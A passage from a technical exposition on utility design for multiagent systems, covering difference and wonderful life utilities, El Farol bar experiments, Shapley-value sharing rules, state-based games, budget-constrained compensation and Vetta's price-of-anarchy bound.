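Uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(c, a₋ᵢ) = [W(b, a₋ᵢ) − hᵢ(a₋ᵢ)] − [W(c, a₋ᵢ) − hᵢ(a₋ᵢ)]
= W(b, a₋ᵢ) − W(c, a₋ᵢ)

W therefore changes by exactly as much as the moving agent's utility, so this is a potential game with W as its potential. At a joint action that maximises W, no agent can raise W by moving alone, so no agent can raise its own utility either. The best joint action is therefore always an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1. The proof holds for any W, including one that is not a sum over resources.

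Subtracting the right term can remove most of the noise. In the example with 100 noisy agents, W is the agent's own contribution plus everyone else's. Setting hᵢ to the sum of everyone else's contributions leaves only the agent's own, so one trial of each action is enough. Real agents usually affect the value of one another's actions, so some noise remains.

*Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) describes two standard ways to make the best joint action an equilibrium: give every agent W, or give each agent its marginal contribution. Both are difference utilities, where hᵢ is zero in the first and the value of W without agent i in the second. Since hᵢ cancels when an agent compares two actions, every choice of hᵢ gives the same equilibria.

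Some of those equilibria may be poor. Suppose that site A is worth 1.00, site B 0.99 and site C 0.01. One vehicle can go to A or B, and another can go to A or C. If the first vehicle is at A and the second at C, W is 1.01. The first vehicle contributes 1.00 at A and would contribute 0.99 at B. The second contributes 0.01 at C and would contribute nothing at A. Neither has a reason to move, although W would be 1.99 with the first vehicle at B and the second at A. Both vehicles would have to move to reach that arrangement, and W falls if the first moves alone.

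This equilibrium achieves 51% of the optimum. That is close to the worst case, because every equilibrium achieves at least half when W has diminishing returns and never decreases as agents are added. The subtracted term cannot improve that guarantee. Because W and marginal contribution have the same price of anarchy, *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) calculates it for one from its value for the other.

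### Choosing what to subtract

Wolpert and Tumer's best-known difference utility compares what happened with what W would have been if the agent had taken some fixed default action dᵢ:

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(dᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

They named it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. They call the substitution "clamping". If the default is to do nothing, the wonderful life utility equals marginal contribution. Tumer and colleagues note that it resembles two ideas from economics, the tolls proposed by William Vickrey and a mechanism designed by Theodore Groves, which both make people take account of their effects on others.

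The default does not have to be an action that the agent could really take. Suppose an agent has three possible actions, recorded as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The designer can set its default to (0, 0, 0), which removes the agent, or to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which spreads it evenly over all three. The substitution takes place only in the formula for W. Nobody has to work out how the other agents would have reacted to the agent's absence, which would require a model of the whole system. (If the agent's action has already influenced what others did later, the designer has to replace those effects with fixed values as well, or the utility may lose its alignment.)

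Removing the agent is not always the best way to reduce noise. In the following example, an agent chooses between actions X and Y, and Y is always better by 2. Without the agent, W would be 9 when the other agents are quiet and 17 when they are busy.

| Others | Agent's action | W | Marginal contribution | W minus the agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | X | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| Quiet | Y | 12 | 3 | +1 |
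| Busy | X | 20 | 3 | −1 |
| Busy | Y | 22 | 5 | +1 |

Suppose the agent tries Y on a quiet day and X on a busy one. If it learns from W, it receives 12 for Y and 20 for X and wrongly concludes that X is better. If it learns from its marginal contribution, it receives 3 both times and cannot tell the actions apart. The last column shows W minus its average over the agent's own two actions, with the others' actions held fixed. With this utility, the agent receives +1 for Y and −1 for X, whatever the others are doing.

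The last column is an example of the aristocrat utility. If pᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i takes action b, then

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − Σ pᵢ(b) · W(b, a₋ᵢ), summed over all actions b of agent i.

Wolpert and Tumer showed that, under some approximations, this has the lowest expected opacity of any difference utility. But it is hard to use in practice because it depends on the agent's own probabilities, which change as the agent learns. The table assumes that the agent picks X and Y equally often. Once it has learned to pick Y 90% of the time, the average on a quiet day rises from 11 to 11.8, so Y earns 0.2 instead of 1, and X earns −1.8 instead of −1. The gap is still 2, but the older rewards came from a different function and aren't comparable with the new ones. Wolpert and Tumer call this the self-consistency problem.

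One way around it is to use a wonderful life utility whose default is the agent's average action, fixed in advance. This matches the aristocrat utility exactly when W at the average action equals the average of W over the agent's actions, and it should come close when W is fairly smooth. For a task where agents collect tokens on a grid, Tumer and colleagues instead kept the aristocrat utility but assumed that an agent was equally likely to move in each of four directions. This version did well, but no better than the simpler wonderful life utility.

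### Experiments with a crowded bar

Wolpert and his colleagues tested these utilities on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. In the original, people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is only enjoyable if it is not too full. In Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer's *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), 168 agents each choose one of seven nights. If x agents come on a given night, that night is worth

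φ(x) = x · exp(−x/c)

and W is the total for the week. A night is worth most when exactly c agents attend, and c was 6. There were therefore four times as many agents as the bar could comfortably hold in a week.

Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for every night and updated the estimate for the night it had just attended. It then chose its next night at random from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a night is proportional to exp(estimate/T). The agent chooses almost uniformly among the nights when the "temperature" T is high, and nearly always picks the night with the highest estimate when T is low.

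The experiment compared three rewards: W (a "team game"), an equal share of the night's value, and the wonderful life utility with staying at home as the default. The researchers also ran a version in which only one night counted towards W. The convergence times are averages over 50 runs, and the last column comes from a typical run with all seven nights.

| Reward | Weeks to converge, one night counts | Weeks to converge, all nights count | Average W, all nights count |
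|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life | about 250 | under 220 | 13.05 |
| W itself | 1,250 | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| Equal share | performance got worse | performance got worse | 3.25 |

With the wonderful life utility, the agents learned to come in groups of six on six of the nights, while the other 132 all came on the seventh. This is the best possible arrangement, since the six ideal nights are worth 6 × 6/e, or about 13.24, and the crowded night is worth almost nothing. An agent that moved from the crowded night to one of the others would lower W by about 0.03, while its presence in the crowd makes practically no difference to W, so its wonderful life utility is higher if it stays.

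Equal sharing produced the opposite pattern. Each guest's share of a night is φ(x)/x = exp(−x/c), which is always larger on a less crowded night, so the agents spread out until about 24 came every night. That was four times the ideal number, and every night was overcrowded. When only one night counted, every agent did best by attending that night, as with the ten patrols and the shared site.

Agents given W itself as their utility eventually found the best arrangement, as W's alignment would suggest, but they took far longer. Wolpert and colleagues estimate that the wonderful life utility was about 11 times as learnable as W in this problem.

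### The choice of default action

The 1999 experiment used only one default action. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, compared three, in a bar with 60 agents and c = 3:

- staying at home, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- attending every night, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)
- the average action, which puts one seventh of the agent on each night.

All three defaults give aligned utilities with the same equilibria as W, so any difference in performance must come from learning. Over 100 runs of 500 weeks, agents with the average default quickly reached the best possible W, and agents with the stay-at-home default did nearly as well. Agents whose default was to attend every night did badly, and so did agents that learned from W.

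The formula shows why attending every night is such a poor default. The agent did attend on the night it chose, so that night's value is the same in both terms and cancels. The utility then depends only on attendance on the six nights when the agent was absent. It is still aligned, because a night drops out of the sum when the agent chooses it, but the agent has to detect this small effect among the fluctuations in attendance on those six nights.

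In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer then varied the number of nights each agent attended per week from one to six, with 60 agents and 20 runs. The average default did well throughout. As the number of nights increased, performance fell slightly with the stay-at-home default and much more with W. Attending every night was a poor default for agents that went out once or twice a week, but it matched the average default for agents that went out six times. A good default therefore resembles what the agent usually does, and agents that went out six times had an average action of six sevenths on each night, which is almost the same as attending every night.

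Tuning alone does not explain the gap between W and the wonderful life utilities, because Wolpert and Tumer used the temperature that worked best for each reward, between 0.1 and 0.2 for W and between 0.01 and 0.02 for the wonderful life utilities. With the average default, the temperature hardly mattered until it was so high that the agents chose almost at random. With the stay-at-home default, the range of good temperatures was narrower.

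The researchers had to guess the average action, so they assumed that agents choose all nights equally often. This is true at the start of a run but becomes less accurate as agents settle on particular nights. The average default still performed best, so a rough guess was good enough here. However, the bar is a favourable test because agents affect one another only through attendance, and each week's choice has little direct influence on the next. It is harder to work out which effects to replace in a system where one agent's action changes what others can do later.

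### Larger groups

The advantage of difference utilities should grow with the number of agents, and in the bar problem it did. With a few dozen agents, W was an adequate reward. Wolpert and Tumer increased the number to several hundred and measured W after 500 weeks, on a scale where 0 is the value of spreading agents evenly over the week and 1 is the optimum. Agents that learned from W did steadily worse as the group grew, while those that learned from wonderful life utilities declined much less. Among the default actions, the average action scaled best.

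Similarly, *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared a reward shared by a team of language-model agents with a difference reward, which estimates how much worse the team would do without a given agent. For one role, the noise in this estimate was 0.41 times the noise in the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine. The lower noise did not improve training with three agents, but with nine, a version of the difference reward produced a better agent than the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Calculating individual rewards may therefore not be worthwhile for a very small team.

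Yang and Liu are more sceptical. They argue that difference rewards still contain noise from other agents, and that this noise also grows with the size of the group. Whether it does depends on the common objective W. In the standard resource allocation model with diminishing returns, an agent's marginal contribution is never negative and never exceeds the value it would add if it were alone at its resources, so the noise is bounded however many agents there are. If each agent's contribution depends on what all the others do, there may be no such bound. Yang and Liu did not include a difference reward among the methods they trained for comparison.

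One solution applies when engineers have a mathematical model of how an efficient system should look, such as one with evenly loaded servers. Each agent gets an extra signal that shows whether its action moved the system towards that state. In the congestion game, the variance of this signal levelled off at about 2 once there were 100 or more agents. The approach needs a model that correctly indicates which changes would improve the system, whereas a difference utility needs only the common objective, W.

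### What each agent has to know

A less noisy utility may require more information. Wolpert and Tumer list what an agent in the bar problem needs to know about attendance, apart from the formula for φ:

| Assigned utility | Attendance figures needed |
|---|---|
| W itself | All seven nights |
| Equal share | The night the agent attended |
| Wonderful life, default of staying at home | The night the agent attended |
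| Wonderful life, default of attending every night | The six other nights |
| Wonderful life, average default | All seven nights |

The aristocrat utility also needs all seven figures, together with the agent's current probability of choosing each night.

Marginal contribution therefore requires the least information of the aligned utilities in the table. As in the resource allocation model, it requires no more than equal sharing does, and *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) shows that an agent's best action is still the same as if its utility were W.

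The average default performed better in the bar problem, but it needs attendance figures for all seven nights of the week. These may be easy to provide, since they are the same for everyone. The bar could announce them once, and every agent could work out its own utility. If agents can only see what is happening around them, marginal contribution is more practical.

All of this assumes that the designer has a formula for W. Sometimes W is only a measurement, such as the total output of a factory, and nobody can observe what it would have been if one agent had acted differently. The designer then has to estimate the subtracted term with a simulator or a statistical model. If the estimate depends only on the other agents' actions, it cancels when an agent compares its options, so errors in it make the utility noisier but leave it aligned with W. Alignment is at risk only if the agent's own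 action influences the estimate, because the agent can then raise its utility by lowering the estimate instead of raising W.

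## Dividing the total value among the agents

Marginal contributions seldom add up to the value that agents produce together. When the ten patrols crowd the shared site, the sum is too low, but it can also be too high. Suppose two robots can move a crate, a job worth 10, only if both push. Each robot's marginal contribution is 10, because the crate would not move without it, so the two contributions sum to 20. The mismatch does not matter for robots, but an employer who paid two human movers this way would owe them 20 for a job worth 10.

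### When the shares have to add up

Budget balance is necessary when utilities stand for real money or costs. *Characterizing distribution rules for cost sharing games* (Gopalakrishnan, 2013) mentions airports that set landing fees for aircraft of different sizes, telephone companies that divide the cost of infrastructure among calls, and universities that charge departments for computing. If the charges add up to less than the cost, somebody else has to pay the difference, and if they add up to more, the users overpay.

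Economists have studied how to divide a total value for decades, and utility designers have borrowed several of their sharing rules. A designer of machines can use these rules too, but may not need budget balance, which requires the utilities to add up to the total value. If nobody would lose money when the utilities added up to some other number, this requirement only reduces the choice of utilities and can rule out the best ones.

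### The Shapley value

The best-known budget-balanced rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the agents at a resource arrive one at a time, and that each receives the amount by which its arrival raises W. The result depends on the order of arrival, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For agent i in a group S, it is

φᵢ(S) = Σ [ |T|! · (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|! ] · [ W(T ∪ {i}) − W(T) ], summed over all groups T of the other agents in S.

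The first bracket is the probability that exactly the agents in T arrive before agent i. The second is the value agent i adds by joining them.

Suppose three cameras watch the same site, and the site is worth as much as the best picture of it. Camera A's picture is worth 6, camera B's 12 and camera C's 18, so the three cameras together are worth 18.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
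|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Every row sums to 18, so the averages also sum to 18. Equal sharing would give each camera 6. Marginal contribution would give 0 to A, 0 to B and 6 to C, because only removing C would make the best picture worse.

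If the agents are identical, the Shapley value is the same as equal sharing. With j identical agents, each is equally likely to arrive in any position, and the agent in position k adds w(k) − w(k − 1). The average over positions is

(1/j) · [ (w(1) − w(0)) + (w(2) − w(1)) + … + (w(j) − w(j − 1)) ] = w(j)/j,

since everything cancels except w(j) and w(0), which is zero.

Equal sharing and the Shapley value differ when agents are unequal, and equal sharing can leave them with no equilibrium. Suppose cameras A and C each choose one of two identical sites. If they choose different sites, A receives 6 and C receives 18 under either rule. If they choose the same site, equal sharing gives them 9 each. A then gains by joining C whenever they are apart, and C gains by moving away whenever they are together, so no arrangement is stable. The Shapley value gives A only 3 and C 15 when they share a site.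 Both receive more at separate sites, so neither has a reason to move once they are apart.

### The cost of computing it

The formula for one agent's share covers every possible group of the other agents at the resource. There are 4 such groups when three agents share a resource, 512 when ten do and more than 500 million when thirty do. Computing an agent's marginal contribution takes only two evaluations of W, with and without the agent, however many agents share the resource.

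The work needed to compute the Shapley value depends on how many agents use the same resource, so a system of a thousand agents can use it easily if no more than five ever meet at one site. Some objectives also allow a quicker calculation. In the camera example, all three cameras can supply the first 6 units of value, so they split these equally. B and C split the next 6, and C keeps the last 6, which again gives 2 to A, 5 to B and 11 to C. If the agents are identical, each one's share is the total value divided by the number of agents.

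Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, note that computing the shares is hard only when the agents have to query W one group at a time. With a complete table of W's values for all groups, computing the shares would be quick relative to the size of the table, but the table would have 2ⁿ entries.

### The best outcome may not be an equilibrium

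Under equal sharing, the only equilibrium has all ten patrols at the shared site, so even the best equilibrium is poor. A different budget-balanced rule would solve that particular problem. For example, the patrols could have fixed ranks, with the whole value of a site going to the highest-ranked patrol there. The other nine would then receive nothing at the shared site and leave for their private ones.

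This rule fails on other problems, such as the earlier one in which a first vehicle can reach sites worth 1.00 and 0.99 and a second can reach only the better site. If the first vehicle has the higher rank, it receives 1.00 at the better site even when the second is also there, so it chooses that site, and W is 1.00 instead of 1.99. The designer has to fix the ranks before knowing which agent will have a good alternative.

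Marden and Wierman proved in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (2009) that no budget-balanced utilities can guarantee that the best joint action is an equilibrium. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* (2013), they state the result for utilities that are also local and scalable. Roughly, local means that an agent's share at a resource depends only on what happens at that resource, and scalable means that the same rule works for systems of any size.

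Generalising the patrol example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose n agents are at a site worth 1 however many visit it. Under budget balance their shares add up to 1, so the smallest share is at most 1/n. Suppose also that the agent with the smallest share has nowhere else to go, and that every other agent has a private site worth slightly less than its share. If shares only shrink as more agents arrive, each agent with a private site prefers the shared site whatever the others do. All n agents therefore choose the shared site, and W is 1. The optimum leaves one agent there and sends the rest to their private sites, which are together worth nearly 1 − 1/n or more, so W would be close to 2 when n is large.

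A budget-balanced rule thus divides the full value of a site among the agents there, even when most of them add nothing to it, and their shares can keep them from useful work elsewhere. Gopalakrishnan's 2010 thesis gives the resulting limit for objectives with diminishing returns: if a budget-balanced rule of this kind guarantees an equilibrium in every resource allocation problem, its price of stability is at most 1/2. Marginal contribution avoids this limit because it can give zero utility to an unnecessary agent.

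### Which rules guarantee an equilibrium

Like marginal contribution, the Shapley value produces a potential game and so guarantees a pure equilibrium. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman asked which other rules do. They make the following assumptions:

- W is a sum of separate values, one for each resource.
- An agent's utility is the sum of its shares at the resources it chooses, and each share depends only on which agents are there.
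- Resources with the same value function use the same sharing rule.
- The rule has to produce a pure equilibrium for every possible set of resources and every possible list of actions, including actions that use several resources at once.

They proved that the only rules that pass this test are generalised weighted Shapley values. These differ from the ordinary Shapley value in how they divide the effects that agents have on one another. Take cameras A and C at the same site. Their joint value can be written as

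18 = 6 (for A) + 18 (for C) − 6 (for the overlap between them).

The ordinary Shapley value splits the overlap equally, so A receives 6 − 3 = 3 and C receives 18 − 3 = 15. A weighted Shapley value splits it in proportion to fixed weights. If A has twice the weight of C, A bears 4 of the 6 and C bears 2, so they receive 2 and 16. The generalised version adds priority classes, and only the agents in the highest class present take part in the split. If C is in a higher class than A, C bears the whole overlap and they receive 6 and 12. (A high weight or priority is a disadvantage here because the cameras duplicate each other's work. It would be an advantage for agents that are worth more together.)

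Earlier proofs had reached a similar conclusion only for budget-balanced rules. They relied on one especially awkward objective, a resource that costs a fixed amount as soon as anyone uses it, so they left open whether other objectives allowed more freedom. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues showed that the restriction holds for any separable objective, with or without budget balance. In both cases, the rule must be a generalised weighted Shapley value of the total it distributes. The designer can choose that total unless the rule must be budget-balanced, in which case it has to be W.

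The theorem restricts the designer only when agents differ. In the standard model the agents are identical, and any list of numbers f(1), …, f(n) produces a potential game. If each of j agents at a resource receives f(j), they split a total of j · f(j) equally, so f is automatically the Shapley value of that total.

The same paper describes the permitted rules in a second way, as weighted marginal contributions to some objective, which need not be W. For example, the Shapley shares of cameras A and C are their marginal contributions to an objective that counts only half of the overlap:

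6 (for A) + 18 (for C) − 3 (for half the overlap) = 21.

In the patrol example, this objective is the potential function Φ. Without A, Φ would be 18, so A contributes 3. Without C, it would be 6, so C contributes 15. Agents that share value by the ordinary Shapley rule therefore behave as if they were maximising an objective that understates how much they interfere with one another.

The two descriptions suggest different ways to design a rule. Starting from Shapley values lets the designer control the total payout directly, but computing the shares may take exponentially many evaluations. If the designer starts from marginal contributions instead, the shares take little computation but the total is hard to control. A designer who wants both advantages can convert one form into the other before the system starts, which also takes exponentially many evaluations but has to be done only once.

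The theorem also means that a designer who wants a guaranteed equilibrium in every problem gains nothing by looking beyond potential games and their weighted variants. However, its last assumption is strong, because a designer who knows what actions the agents will have needs a guarantee only for those actions. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues mention that when each agent can choose only one resource, other budget-balanced rules sometimes guarantee an equilibrium.

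### Adding a state to the game

All these limits apply to utilities that depend only on the agents' current actions. Marden and Wierman showed that a designer can overcome them by letting the utilities also depend on a state, a record that changes as the agents act. They call the result a state-based game.

One simple state is the actual order in which agents arrived at each site. Each agent receives the value it adds to the agents that were there before it. The payments at a site sum to the site's value, as in each row of the camera table, so the rule is budget-balanced. An agent that moves to a new site arrives last and receives only its marginal contribution there. If W has diminishing returns, the agent's payment at its old site was at least its marginal contribution to that site. A move therefore never raises an agent's payment by more than it raises W, so the best joint action is an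 equilibrium. Computing the payments takes about one evaluation of W per agent instead of one per group.

This requires each site to record the order of arrival and make it available to agents considering a move. Bad equilibria also remain. In the two-vehicle example, if the vehicle with a choice of sites reaches the better site first, it receives 1.00 there and has no reason to leave.

Li and Marden (2013), in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, used a more elaborate state to remove the bad equilibria altogether. In their problem, each agent chooses a number and can communicate only with its neighbours in a network. The designer wants to minimise a cost that depends on all the numbers, and the problem does not involve a budget.

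Without a state, agents that see only their neighbours may be unable to tell one problem from another. Li and Marden (2011), in *Decoupling Coupled Constraints Through Utility Design*, prove this for agents that have to agree on the average of their initial readings. For example, suppose four thermometers in a line start with readings of 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1, and five in another line start with 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.8. Each thermometer in the longer line sees the same initial readings, its own and its neighbours', as some thermometer in the shorter line. If they all use the same local utility function, and agreement on 1 is an equilibrium in the shorter line, it is also an equilibrium in the longer line, even though 1 is the wrong average there.

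In the 2013 design, the state includes each agent's estimates of the numbers that all the agents have chosen. In each round an agent can change its own number and pass part of its estimates to its neighbours. These transfers leave the total of the estimates unchanged, and an agent that changes its own number adjusts its estimate to match. The n estimates of any agent's number therefore always add up to n times the true value, so if all the agents agree on an estimate, it is correct. Each agent's assigned cost combines the common cost, as estimated by the agent and its neighbours, with a penalty for disagreement between their estimates.

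Li and Marden proved that in every equilibrium of this game, all the estimates are correct and the common cost is as low as possible. The proof requires a convex common cost (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), a connected network, and a mild further condition that any network with an odd number of agents meets. The resource allocation model does not meet these assumptions because its choices are discrete.

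The design requires extra memory and communication. Each of the n agents stores n estimates, so the whole system stores n², or a million for a thousand agents. In each round an agent may also send up to n numbers to every neighbour. Li and Marden simulated ten agents that divided their traffic among five routes, each in contact with at most two others. Every agent had to keep 50 estimates, one for each agent and route. The system did worse at first than a central algorithm with full information, but took a comparable time to settle. The design also depends on reliable messages, because an estimate that one agent gives away and no other receives would make the totals wrong.

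A smaller state is sometimes enough. In the 2011 design, agents can already judge their own effect on the common cost but have to respect shared limits, such as the capacity of a link. Each agent keeps an estimate of how close the system is to breaking each limit, instead of an estimate for each agent. With one version of the utilities, the agents may exceed the limits until they settle, while another version keeps them within the limits throughout.

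### Paying volunteers from a fixed budget

Some designers can choose what agents are paid but not what participation costs them. A video platform, for example, can pay creators but does not know how much time and money each one spends. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. A platform has a budget B and receives value v(S) when the group S of agents takes part. Adding agents never lowers v and has diminishing returns. Agent i has a private cost cᵢ and decides whether to join. The payments may depend on who joins but not on the costs, and their total may never exceed B. The benchmark is the most valuable group whose costs total at most B, which only someone who knew all the costs could find.

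The two familiar rules become

Shapley payment: B · φᵢ(S) / v(S)

marginal-contribution payment: B · [ v(S) − v(S without i) ] / v(S).

With a budget of 90, the three cameras would receive Shapley payments of 10, 25 and 55. Their marginal-contribution payments would be 0, 0 and 30, and the platform would keep the other 60. Because the platform may spend less than its budget, it can use marginal contributions even though it pays the cameras real money.

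The start-up Parallel, which is building a search engine for AI agents, already estimates Shapley values to decide how much to pay publishers whose work the agents use. But Anagnostides and colleagues found that participants can have no pure equilibrium under the Shapley payment rule, even when every agent's cost is a tiny fraction of the budget. This does not contradict the theorem of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, because the rule divides by v(S) so that payments always total the budget B, whoever takes part. The Shapley value of a constant total is an equal split, so the scaled payments are no longer the Shapley values of the total paid out.

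Marginal-contribution payments always have a pure equilibrium, provided that every cost is below B. An agent outside the group S gains by joining if

B · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ] / v(S with i) > cᵢ, or equivalently v(S with i) · (1 − cᵢ/B) > v(S).

Every profitable decision to join therefore raises the quantity

v(S) · Π (1 − cⱼ/B), multiplied over all agents j in S,

and the same calculation in reverse shows that every profitable decision to leave raises it too. As in a potential game, the changes must therefore end at an equilibrium.

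Every pure equilibrium achieves at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the benchmark, where λ is the largest cost as a fraction of the budget. This bound is close to one half when all the costs are small. Suppose the budget is 100, one contributor is worth 100 and has no costs, and a hundred small contributors are each worth 1 and have costs of 1. A small contributor that joined the large one would receive 100 × 1/101, or about 0.99, which is less than its cost, so it stays out. The platform gets a value of 100, although the budget could have covered everyone's costs for a value of 200. Shapley payments give the same result here, because the two rules coincide when contributions add up.

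No deterministic rule that does not depend on the agents' costs can guarantee more than half of the optimum. Such a rule makes the same payments in any two situations that differ only in those costs, and Anagnostides and colleagues found a pair in which an equilibrium that the rule cannot avoid in one situation is far from optimal in the other.

Agents that join and leave whenever doing so benefits them may need exponentially many steps to reach a pure equilibrium. Finding one is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of local search problems with no known fast algorithm. Participants on a real platform are more likely to learn from experience. Many simple learning methods lead to coarse correlated equilibria, patterns of play in which no agent would have done better on average by always joining or always staying out. If λ is below one half, these patterns achieve at least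 (1 − 2λ)/2 of the benchmark on average, or 49% if no cost exceeds 1% of the budget. The guarantee also holds for Shapley payments, so a platform that uses them can still expect a reasonable result from participants who learn, even if their choices never settle down.

Large costs are harder to handle. An agent whose cost equals the whole budget gains nothing by joining and may stay out, which leaves the platform with nothing. A rule that chooses at random between marginal-contribution payments and a scheme that selects a single agent avoids this problem and guarantees a third of the benchmark on average.

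The guarantees also depend on how many contributions each agent can choose from. For example, a creator who can publish any selection of videos has many possible contributions, each with its own private cost. With m possible contributions in total, the best guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/log m, even with random payments and a single creator. If some participants are harmful and have no costs, no rule that pays from a fixed budget can guarantee any fraction of the benchmark, because payments cannot be negative and nothing keeps those participants out.

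## Computing how bad an equilibrium can be

### A bad equilibrium with two agents

Marginal contribution can leave agents at a poor equilibrium, as the earlier example of two vehicles and three sites showed. The table shows a version with rounder numbers, in which each site again counts only once, even if both patrols cover it. Patrol 1 can cover site A, worth 1, or site B, worth 0.9. Patrol 2 can cover site A or site C, which is worth 0.1.

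| Patrol 1 | Patrol 2 | W | Utility of patrol 1 | Utility of patrol 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | A | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The equilibrium with patrol 1 at A and patrol 2 at C is worth 1.1, while the best arrangement is worth 1.9. The ratio is about 0.58.

The ratio falls as B becomes more valuable and C becomes less so. If B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, the bad arrangement is worth 1 and the best one is worth 2. The bad arrangement still counts as an equilibrium because both patrols are indifferent about moving. Marginal contribution therefore cannot guarantee a ratio above one half on any class that includes such problems.

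### Vetta's guarantee of one half

The matching guarantee of at least one half comes from a theorem that Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 for a broad family called valid utility games. In these games, W has diminishing returns, every agent receives at least its marginal contribution to W, and the agents' utilities add up to no more than W. If W also never falls when agents cover more resources, every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimum.

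Marginal contribution meets these conditions whenever W has diminishing returns. The utilities add up to no more than W because, if the agents arrived one at a time, their additions would sum to W, and each agent would add at least as much as it would if it came last. Equal sharing also meets them, because an equal share is the average of these additions and the marginal contribution is the smallest of them.

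For the proof, let e be an equilibrium and o the best joint action. The following chain starts from W(e), and no line is larger than the one before it. The last column gives the values for the two patrols.

| Quantity | Why it is no larger than the line above | Two patrols |
|---|---|---|
| W(e) | | 1.1 |
| Σ Uᵢ(e) | Utilities add up to no more than W | 1.1 |
| Σ Uᵢ(oᵢ, e₋ᵢ) | No agent gains by switching alone | 0.9 |
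| Σ [W(oᵢ, e₋ᵢ) − W(e₋ᵢ)] | Each agent receives at least its marginal contribution | 0.9 |
| W(e and o combined) − W(e) | Diminishing returns | 0.9 |
| W(o) − W(e) | Covering more never lowers W | 0.8 |

We use diminishing returns by adding the agents' optimal choices to the equilibrium, one agent at a time, until everything in e or o is covered. Each agent's optimal choice adds no more here than it would add to the other agents' equilibrium choices alone, because more is already covered. The gains from these steps sum to the combined value minus W(e).

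The first and last lines give W(e) ≥ W(o) − W(e), so W(e) ≥ W(o)/2. When B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, every line of the chain equals 1, so W(e) = W(o)/2 and one half is the exact worst case.

Without diminishing returns there may be no useful guarantee. For example, the two robots that can move a crate worth 10 only by pushing together might each also have a small job worth 0.1 that they can do alone. If both are doing their small jobs, a robot that switched to the crate by itself would achieve nothing, so this is an equilibrium. It is worth 0.2, or 2% of the optimum, and this ratio approaches zero as the crate's value grows. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) recovers a guarantee for such problems by considering only equilibria in which no group of agents can gain by changing their choices together. This excludes the robots' bad equilibrium, because both would gain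 by going to the crate together.

The guarantee improves if returns diminish only mildly. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (2016) reviews a version of Vetta's bound that depends on the curvature c of W. Curvature is 0 if contributions add up, and 1 if some contribution can become worthless once everything else is in place. The guarantee is 1/(1 + c), which is between one half and 1.

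The first applications of Vetta's theorem, according to *The power of mediators* (2025), were competing firms' choice of locations, selfish routing and auctions of several items. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) applies the theorem to a model of rival generative AI systems and concludes that competition between them preserves at least half of the best possible social welfare. For a designer of agents, the most important special case is what Vetta called a basic utility system, in which each agent receives exactly its marginal contribution.

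*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) shows that the worst case for valid utility games in general is still one half when a designer makes each agent maximise a weighted average of its own utility and W. The two-patrol problem with B worth 1 and C worth 0 is again the example that proves this.

### Smoothness

Vetta's proof compares an equilibrium with the optimum by asking what would happen if each agent switched alone to its part of the optimum. Many other proofs do the same, and Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, turned the common pattern into a definition. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if

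Σ Uᵢ(oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(a)

for every pair of joint actions a and o. If the utilities also add up to no more than W, then at any equilibrium e

W(e) ≥ Σ Uᵢ(e) ≥ Σ Uᵢ(oᵢ, e₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(e),

and rearranging gives W(e) ≥ [λ/(1 + μ)] · W(o). Vetta's games are (1, 1)-smooth, which gives one half.

The definition requires the inequality to hold for every joint action a, although the proof uses it only at equilibria. Because of this stronger requirement, the bound can also cover agents that never settle on a single joint action. Suppose their actions follow a joint probability distribution, perhaps because they learn from shared experience or respond to the same signal. As with the platform's participants, this distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent could raise its expected utility by committing in advance to one fixed action. Agent i's part of the optimum,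 oᵢ, is such an action, so averaging both sides of each inequality above gives the same bound, with the expected value of W in place of W(e).

Learning agents come close to this condition if they have low regret. An agent's regret is the average utility it missed by not playing the best single action throughout. Simple learning algorithms make regret shrink towards zero whatever the other agents do. If n agents each have an average regret of at most ε, the same chain of inequalities gives

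average W ≥ [λ · W(o) − n · ε] / (1 + μ).

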